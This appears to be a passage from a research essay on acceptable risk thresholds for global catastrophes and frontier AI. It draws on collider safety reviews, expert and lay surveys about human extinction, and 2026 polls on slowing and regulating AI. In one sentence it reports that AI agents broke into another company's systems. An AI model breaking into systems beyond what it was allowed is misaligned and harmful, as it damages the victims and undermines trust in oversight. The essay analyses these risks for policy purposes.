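In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that was expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the yearly risk of a catastrophe from the colliders would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵ to be consistent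 with existing policy on radiation, even if future generations were given no weight.

These figures were upper limits from one kind of evidence, and the physicists thought the true risk was far lower. Kent objected to the claim that the limits were reassuring by themselves.

CERN published another review in 2008, before it started the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewers calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on Earth without destroying it. Critics had replied to earlier versions of this argument that anything a cosmic ray creates would fly straight through the Earth, while something made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The new review therefore also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such particles and have survived for a very long time. Their survival is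 also better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be alive to observe an Earth that had been destroyed.

Any such calculation could itself contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the probability of a disaster should include the chance that the safety argument is wrong. If *A* is the event that the argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

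P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in 10¹⁵, but the argument behind it has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the risk would be one in a million if it did. The total risk is then about one in a billion, a million times higher than the calculated risk. Below a certain point, a smaller calculated risk is no longer reassuring unless others have checked the reasoning or reached the same answer independently.

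### From one person's death to everyone's

Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ is far stricter than the British limits on a person's yearly risk of death. Each person's risk of dying in an event that kills everyone equals the probability of the event, so a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would be broadly acceptable under the British rule. The table compares several ways of extending existing limits to extinction. The third row uses the most lenient of the acceptable levels for an accident that kills 1,000 people, reduced in proportion to the larger number of deaths in an extinction.

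| Basis of the limit | Highest acceptable yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Individual risk, British upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk, British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| Limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled to eight billion | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

An individual limit allows so much more because, like Jones's models, it doesn't account for how many people die together. A yearly risk to each person of one in a million could mean about 8,000 scattered deaths a year, or a one in a million chance that everyone dies at once. Over a century, that chance of extinction adds up to one in 10,000, the same as Ord's estimate for all natural hazards combined.

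Even the lenient limits on individual risk would constrain AI. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of a 0.1% risk over a century is about one in 100,000 a year. That is in the middle of the British range, where an operator would have to keep adding safety measures until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century would be about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper limit.

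Jones calculates that someone with an average income and a *γ* of 2 should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth, which is 170 times the British upper limit. His figure is higher partly because a nuclear power station gives its neighbours electricity they could get in other ways, while the AI he considers would greatly raise their incomes. Surgery, which Bostrom uses as his comparison, can carry a far higher risk than any nuclear regulator would allow, but the patient has agreed to it.

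There is also a good argument for a stricter limit. An impersonal longtermist would add at least a hundred trillion future lives to the eight billion, which would make the scaled limit in the third row more than 10,000 times lower. But no AI developer could show that a powerful system met even a limit of one in 8 trillion. The collider physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic ray collisions as evidence of safety, but superintelligence has no comparable natural record. Either limit would therefore ban powerful AI systems in practice, whatever their true risk.

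A limit on the risk from AI alone also leaves out background risk. It could forbid an AI with a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction even if that AI would remove a one in 100 chance of extinction from other sources. Cost-benefit analysis can take that reduction into account.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) would be intolerable without adequate precautions. A month later, Koessler and colleagues distinguished three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, and a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, it might limit how much a model may increase the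 chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it is recommended only as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination. Capabilities are a better guide, although a dangerous ability does little harm if nobody who wants to misuse it can access the model. Risk is what matters, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

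Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold indirectly. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps by which a model could cause harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would be too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers can test for. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform such decisions, but not to settle them until the estimates become more reliable.

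Whoever sets a risk threshold also has to decide which harms count. A threshold might cover only harm within 12 months, but developing a biological weapon can take several years. It might cover only the risk that a model adds, which depends on the baseline. If each company compares its model with the dangerous models it expects from its competitors, every company can conclude that its own adds little, and the total risk may still become very high.

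Experts broadly agree that companies alone should not set thresholds for advanced AI systems. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) sent 98 statements to 379 specialists in AI research and policy in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), leaving thresholds to companies alone scored −1.43. Participants wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a system had crossed a threshold (+1.56), and they thought conflicts of interest could influence the process (+1.54).

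They were less sure what the thresholds should be. They tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be expressed in numbers. They had no consensus on how to justify a particular level. The survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have made support for them look stronger than it was.

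Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. AI companies mainly governed themselves, and they loosely defined both their thresholds and their responses to crossing them.

### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

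A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. A statistician who sees no failures in three million independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Nobody can run such trials for extinction, because a single failure would kill everyone.

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare failure by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If a plane has three systems and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion, provided they fail independently. If a company used three copies of the same AI model to check one another, this condition probably wouldn't hold, because a flaw in one copy would likely be in all of them.

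Risk estimates for AI are also less reliable than those for technologies with a longer history. Koessler and colleagues point to the small number of past incidents, a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the possibility of disasters that nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in a country's defences.

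OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting during the AI Action Summit where experts discussed whether limits like those in older industries could be applied to AI. Several of them thought AI was too new and had too many uses for similar limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair point about when to start discussing limits, but nuclear engineers were studying machines with one main purpose and fairly few ways to fail.

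People can try to make a disaster's probability easier to estimate by dividing the disaster into stages. For a biological attack, the stages might be planning it, obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If a terrorist group has a 10% chance of completing each of the five stages, its chance of success is one in 100,000. If the chance is 20% at each stage, it is about one in 3,000, or 32 times higher. Few experts could say with confidence whether 10% or 20% was correct, yet if a risk threshold fell between the two results, their answer would determine whether the risk exceeded it.

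A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose the 10%. Koessler and colleagues suggest using a different assessor for each stage and including assessors from outside the company. Splitting up the stages would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the final result. These measures reduce the temptation to cheat, but they don't provide the missing evidence. In the experiment that AI Impacts described, changing the form of a question made people's estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower. A difference that large is enough to move the same technology from far above a limit to far below it.

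## What people believe about human extinction

How much extinction risk is acceptable depends on how bad extinction would be, and longtermists think nearly all of the harm lies in the loss of future generations. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested testing whether people agree by asking them to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99% than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because killing the last 1% also destroys humanity's future.

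### Whether extinction is far worse than near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this comparison on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They lowered the smaller death toll to 80%, to make recovery more plausible, and did not specify the catastrophe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether losing the first 80% of people or the remaining 20% was worse.

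With eight billion people alive, the first 80% is 6.4 billion lives and the last 20% is 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only people alive now should say losing the first 80% is four times as bad as losing the last 20%. Someone who also counts a hundred trillion future lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, should say losing the last 20% is about 16,000 times as bad as losing the first 80%.

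Some participants answered this question as written, and others answered one of four changed versions. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the second, it left people unable to have children. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. In the fourth, humanity, if it survived, would go on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought losing the last 20% was worse.

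| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit predicted, most people first answer that losing the first 80% of humanity is worse than losing the rest. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. A reminder of those consequences roughly doubled the share who gave the longtermist answer, which supports this explanation, but at least half of those who read it still thought losing the first 80% was worse.

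In the infertility version, the higher British figure may reflect concern for people who would never be born or for the ageing last generation. The American increase was too small to rule out chance.

The utopian version both makes the future long and wonderful and guarantees that humanity recovers from losing 80% of its people. Participants who answered the plain question might have assumed that civilisation would never recover, in which case losing 80% of people would already mean losing most of the future. Few people expect a utopia. In a separate American sample, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse.

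Participants said which loss was worse, but not by how much. Someone who thinks that losing the last 20% is twice as bad would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is 16,000 times as bad. So even the 77% in the utopian version may not believe that the future holds astronomically more value than the present.

### How likely people think extinction is

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. About two-thirds of the participants who were asked said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within a century. About 7% of the Americans and 9% of the Chinese said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

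The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The median Chinese participant said 15%, but only 143 people took part in that study and the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. About a quarter of participants in each country put the chance below 1%.

People seem less worried about human extinction when a survey asks when it will happen. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Both results can be true, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance this century doesn't expect it to happen.

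Participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the first American study, 40% in China, and 20% and 22% in two later American groups. In the first study, 71% of Americans set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

A 30% chance of losing eight billion people over a century equals 24 million expected deaths a year, nearly two-fifths of current deaths from all causes. The threshold therefore looks high even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. A defender of the threshold could say that a top priority has to be something people can do a lot about. In the first study, 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they might have doubted that it could do much more.

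The *T*/*L* rule sets a different kind of threshold, the reduction in risk that would justify a delay, and Coleman and colleagues did not ask about delays. Even so, the two ways of thinking differ greatly. With a billion years ahead, someone who accepted the rule and put the risk at 5% would wait up to 50 million years to remove it. Someone who refused a ten-year pause unless it removed a 30% risk would be acting as if humanity had only about 33 years left.

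### Spending and priorities

The median American in the first study thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. Greaves and MacAskill begin to doubt their own thesis when spending reaches roughly 11%.

But approving of spending is easy when nothing else has to be cut. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of only transport and car crashes.

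Some participants also contradicted themselves. In the first study, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but 71% estimated the risk to be below the threshold they had set for making it the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, half of the participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they still gave extinction about the same priority as the other participants did, relative to healthcare, education and other issues.

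Even the lower threshold hardly reflects the size of the loss. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so an expected-value calculation would make the world's threshold about 8,000 times lower. Someone who gave 9.5% for the world could have set a threshold at most about ten times higher for the city, because no probability exceeds 100%.

In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values, and 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to use the method to answer questions about extinction. Their thresholds and priorities were about the same as those of untrained people, but their median estimate of the risk was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

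Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but they also suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the training to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly the way it taught. The training also did not address whether future lives count, so someone who cares only about people alive now could calculate perfectly and still put healthcare first.

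Priorities also seem less fixed when the two experiments are compared. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over current issues, untrained participants in the training experiment averaged −0.68, while participants in the city experiment who did not see the city question averaged +0.54. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two experiments had different participants and question orders. In the 2019 research by Schubert and colleagues, Americans said on average that reducing extinction risk deserved funding more than education or healthcare did.

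### Whether people value humanity's continuation

People may want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to how many happy lives the future contains. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare populations such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years and a billion people at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer future, even though both options had the same total years of life (300 billion in this example) and the same total happiness.

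A total utilitarian would be indifferent between these futures, so the preference suggests that people value continuation for its own sake. This fits the 2026 paper, in which the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included that it would destroy all human progress and that people have a duty to protect future generations.

This gives longtermists some support, but it does not justify the numbers they use. Someone who wants humanity to continue might be content with a million people on one planet, and would then have little reason to care whether space settlement could support 10⁵² lives. The preference also does not show that people think a billion more years would be a thousand times better than a million. The *T*/*L* rule depends on value growing in proportion to time, as well as on a wish for humanity to last.

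Other studies have tested whether people think that adding people makes the world better. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) found that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This counts against the person-affecting view. They also describe a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that both the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were relevant, while 15% thought that only the suffering was.

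The same participants thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, and they valued high average welfare as well as high total welfare. In both respects they differed from total utilitarians. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. When prompted to reflect, they moved towards preferring higher total welfare.

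Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the finding about creating people because he expects the answers to depend heavily on which populations people compare. An unpublished British survey of 198 people, described in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, lends his caution some support. In it, 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years, although the larger population would live 24 times as many years in total.

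### Concern for future generations

People may also give the future too little weight because they find it hard to feel for those who will live in it. In four experiments with 4,698 people, *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) found that participants felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. Imagining the future person's suffering led them to value the welfare of future generations more.

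Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that favoring the present may also reflect a rational preference for more certain outcomes. Someone who chooses bednets over AI safety research might care just as much about future people but doubt that the research will help them.

Some people hold longtermist views, and Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure them. People with higher scores were more concerned about extinction, felt more responsible for humanity's long-term survival, and were more supportive of policies that protect future generations. These correlations between attitudes do not show that learning about longtermism would change anyone's politics.

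More recent experiments suggest that concern for future people can grow. Syropoulos (2025) describes three online studies, with more than 8,700 participants, in which briefly prompting people to consider the long-term consequences of their actions helped them extend their moral concern to future generations. *Longtermist education interventions increase concern for and action to protect future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2025) reports a similar effect from teaching. These results are compatible with the failed attempts to change people's priorities, because someone can come to care more about future generations and still think healthcare is more urgent.

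### Whether common belief counts against longtermism

Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) suggests that this kind of research might show how much people want to spend on protecting the long-term future, and might also reveal biases that need correcting. These two uses conflict, because the same answer could be treated as a reason to reject longtermism or as a mistake.

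Philosophers often test a moral theory against people's judgements about particular cases, so a theory that nearly everyone finds absurd needs unusually strong arguments. But people disagree about extinction. About one in five gave the longtermist answer when asked the plain question, and half of the British participants did so after a short reminder. If a moral theory only has to fit what almost everyone believes, these results rule out neither longtermism nor its rivals.

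Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with longtermists if they thought more carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. However, the effect was modest. The study also included a one-sided reminder of what humanity would lose through extinction, with nothing comparable about the 6.4 billion people who would die in the smaller catastrophe.

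The answers about probability are even weaker evidence against longtermism. People's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a million-fold when they answered in the form "1 in X", and nobody knows whether their thresholds would fall as much. If a 30% threshold did, it would be about one in 3 million, much closer to the tiny risks that concern longtermists. Most people might still say extinction is not likely enough to come first, but the apparent conflict with the *T*/*L* rule would be far smaller.

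Survey results also depend on whom researchers ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. The participants in Coleman and colleagues' studies came from online panels and answered between July 2022 and March 2024, so their answers cannot show what people think after the events of 2026. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that started in May 2025, will use nationally representative surveys.

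Even a stable belief that everyone shared could be wrong. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and their agreement did not justify it. But if common judgements are too unreliable to count against strong longtermism, longtermists also cannot use them as evidence that it is good to create happy lives or that humanity should continue.

People's wish for humanity to continue partly supports premise 1, about the value of the future. Their thresholds conflict with premise 5, about maximising expected value, even when only present lives count. Some of that conflict therefore probably comes from people failing to grasp large numbers and small probabilities, which is weak evidence about whether future people matter.

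### Reasons that citizens can accept

Someone could accept all this and reply that a government needs more than a true moral theory to justify its laws. On a common view in political philosophy, laws that coerce people should rest on reasons that citizens with different moral and religious beliefs can accept. On this view, a donor may give $4,000 to AI safety research for the sake of people who might live in a million years, but a government that bans research owes the researchers and patients it affects a justification they could accept.

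Coleman and colleagues also warn that when the public and experts disagree about extinction, people may not understand or accept the policies experts recommend, which could cause avoidable conflict. A pause that voters did not understand might end as soon as another party won an election.

This is a good argument against basing a long and costly pause on the sheer number of future lives, but a much weaker one against protecting humanity in general. Most participants think extinction would be bad and that something can be done about it, and in the 2026 studies they thought governments were best placed to act. Many could accept a government's case for more safety spending if it appealed to their concern for their own lives and their wish for humanity to continue.

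Future generations cannot vote, and on the longtermist view they have the most to lose. A government that considered only what present citizens would accept might neglect future generations, much as governments once neglected people who were not allowed to vote. Citizens' first answers to a survey may also differ from what they can accept, since many answered differently once the question mentioned the future.

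## What the public wants done about AI

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and several industry leaders had called for slower development. Most people wanted slower development and more government regulation, but very few wanted to stop AI.

These answers are easy to overinterpret because they address separate questions: whether AI does more harm than good, how fast it should develop, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much people would give up to avoid one. Someone may enjoy using AI every day and still want companies to build the next version more slowly. People who think extinction very unlikely may also refuse to accept any avoidable risk of it.

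### Whether AI does more harm than good

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. They were less negative about its effect on themselves. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 11% saw a positive impact. The other half were unsure or didn't answer, so opinion in this poll was less settled but no more favourable.

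In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to a Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In Britain, 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, according to King's College London research described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

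People can have a low opinion of AI without supporting any particular policy. Nearly two-thirds of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to make education worse. They might want limits on its use in schools, but a pause in training new models wouldn't remove existing chatbots from classrooms.

### How fast AI should develop

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

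In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while almost a third were unsure or didn't answer. A CBS News/YouGov poll also offered the option of stopping AI completely, which very few people chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes this to people's hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs and their belief that the United States needs AI to compete.

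| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most want AI to slow down, very few want it stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Slowing down would be good 55%, bad 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Government does too little to regulate AI 67%, about the right amount 22% |

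The AP-NORC and ABC polls used randomly recruited panels, which usually represent the whole population better than panels of volunteers. Both polls had a margin of error of three percentage points or less, so sampling error cannot explain such large majorities.

The answers may partly reflect a few weeks of alarming news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. None of the published results show how long a slowdown people want. Someone could say that AI should slow down because they agree with Amodei that an extra year or two would help, or because they agree with Lifland that many years are necessary.

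The polls also don't show what people would do if caution meant falling behind China. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. If the American lead is only six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a slowdown of any length could conflict with that goal unless China slowed down too.

When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

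People who put safety first may still assume that the United States will keep its lead over China in AI. To find out how firm their preference is, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want a slowdown if it let China overtake the United States.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans said the growth of AI brought a "high risk" of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction.

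People might call the risk of extinction "high" if they think the chance is 50%, or if they think it is only 2%, because 2% is a lot when everyone might die. In the same poll, only 17% of people called AI extremely bad for society, the worst available rating. Even if all of them also saw a high risk of extinction, nearly half of the 33% who saw a high risk did not choose that rating. Many of these people probably did not mean that AI was likely to kill everyone.

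The answers about benefits are also hard to take literally. Only 34% thought AI had a big chance of making everyday tasks easier, which is almost the same share that saw a high risk of extinction. Only 20% thought it had a big chance of making people more productive. Some people may have been expressing a general dislike of AI, which would fit the affect heuristic.

Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australian adults by text message whether they thought AI posed a risk of wiping out humanity within 20 years. A quarter said yes, up from a fifth in 2023. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably have answered yes or no.

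More people fear losing control of AI than fear extinction from it. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,800 Russians from 3 to 6 November 2026. In it, 18% said that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, 41% said they were probably justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated. People who believe that control could fail may expect anything from a bad accident to a takeover, so their answers cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe either.

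### Choosing between safety and innovation

Survey experiments can measure priorities better than single questions because they make people choose between things they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.

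The proposals differed in up to three respects: whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between purposes. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. People also preferred rules written by governments and rules that applied internationally, but these effects were only about a quarter as large as the effect of purpose.

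The 60% to 40% majority is much narrower than the 73% to 23% majority in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The experiment covered more countries and took place nine months earlier. Participants also had to weigh other features of each proposal, and they had just read about AI's benefits as well as its risks. People do seem to support safety, but less strongly when the alternative is spelled out.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Chinese participants also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that public pressure will produce a treaty between the two countries. People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly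 than others.

The experiment did not specify how much innovation people would lose. It also dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, so it cannot show how people would weigh safety against innovation if the danger were human extinction.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely US voters on stronger measures on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three choices between policies for the most advanced systems.

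| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. Campaigners for a ban could mislead people by citing only the first figure, as could AI companies by citing only the second.

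The "ban" was also closer to a pause with no fixed end, since it would have prohibited systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with this and also preferred standards to the ban. Their answers may be consistent, because the ban would have stopped every advance and the statement covered only machines smarter than people. But surveys often find high agreement with a statement when they offer no alternative.

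The institute's interests are a reason for caution about its results. The wording of the mandatory standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which probably made it more attractive. But the institute published its full questions, and its finding that voters prefer standards to a ban agrees with the CBS poll.

Its sample came from panels that anyone can join, and its results by age conflict with those of two polls that used random samples. Concern about AI rose from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the ABC poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society (65%, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over), and in the AP-NORC poll they worried more than people over 60 about the pace of development. The questions were different, but the random samples are more reliable evidence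 of which generation is more cautious.

### Whether AI should be as safe as flying

In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, argues that AI falls far short of that standard. He puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

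He doesn't show the calculation in the article, but he compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which suggests that he divided one expected yearly death toll by another. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, enough to fill five planes a day with about 330 people each. Over the 75 years to 2100, that is 45 million deaths, or 0.56% of eight billion people. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 28% of humanity on average gives the same total.

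The ratio depends heavily on that average. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would make AI about 14,000 times as deadly as flying. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the ratio would be about 1,400.

The comparison also depends on how often a person flies. Among eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year from AI would give each person an annual risk of about one in 13,000. Someone who takes two flights a year has a one in 15 million chance of dying in a crash that year, so AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous for them as flying. For a flight attendant who works on 300 flights a year, the risk from flying is one in 100,000, and AI would be less than eight times as dangerous.

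People can estimate the risk of a plane crash by counting past crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened. The ratio also gives the same weight to millions of deaths in a single disaster as to millions of separate deaths.

The Australians probably did not have any of this in mind. A question about the safety of AI systems might make people think of a self-driving car or a medical program that should rarely fail. A limit of 150 expected deaths a year, applied literally to extinction, would allow an annual risk of only about one in 53 million.

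The 94% is therefore better evidence that Australians want strict rules than that they have chosen a particular limit. Their other answers support this. When they had to choose, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much.

### How much risk people would accept for large benefits

The Australian survey also asked participants a question similar to the one Jones and Bostrom try to answer with models. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

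This is far more cautious than a simple calculation of life expectancy. For someone with 40 years left, the deal adds 20 years, and a 1% chance of immediate death reduces that 60-year expectancy by about seven months. In Bostrom's simplest model, people should accept a risk of up to 33% for that benefit. The result lends some support to Häggström, who expected the average person to refuse a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe even for a lifespan of 1,000 years.

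It also contrasts with the studies by Coleman and colleagues, in which the median participant would make preventing extinction society's top priority only if the risk was at least 20% to 40%. People may think it much worse to create a new danger than to leave an existing one alone. They may also have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or objected to risking the lives of people who had not agreed to it. The published result doesn't show which reasons people had.

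Noetel reports that 80% of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

The ten-year delay removes 0.45 percentage points of risk for each year of waiting. In the earlier calculations for people alive today, a year's delay was worthwhile if it removed at least about 0.2 points when AI brought only faster growth, or about 0.6 points when AI also halved mortality. So the 80% could be answering out of self-interest if they expect moderate benefits from AI, and their answer is not evidence that they share the longtermist view of the future.

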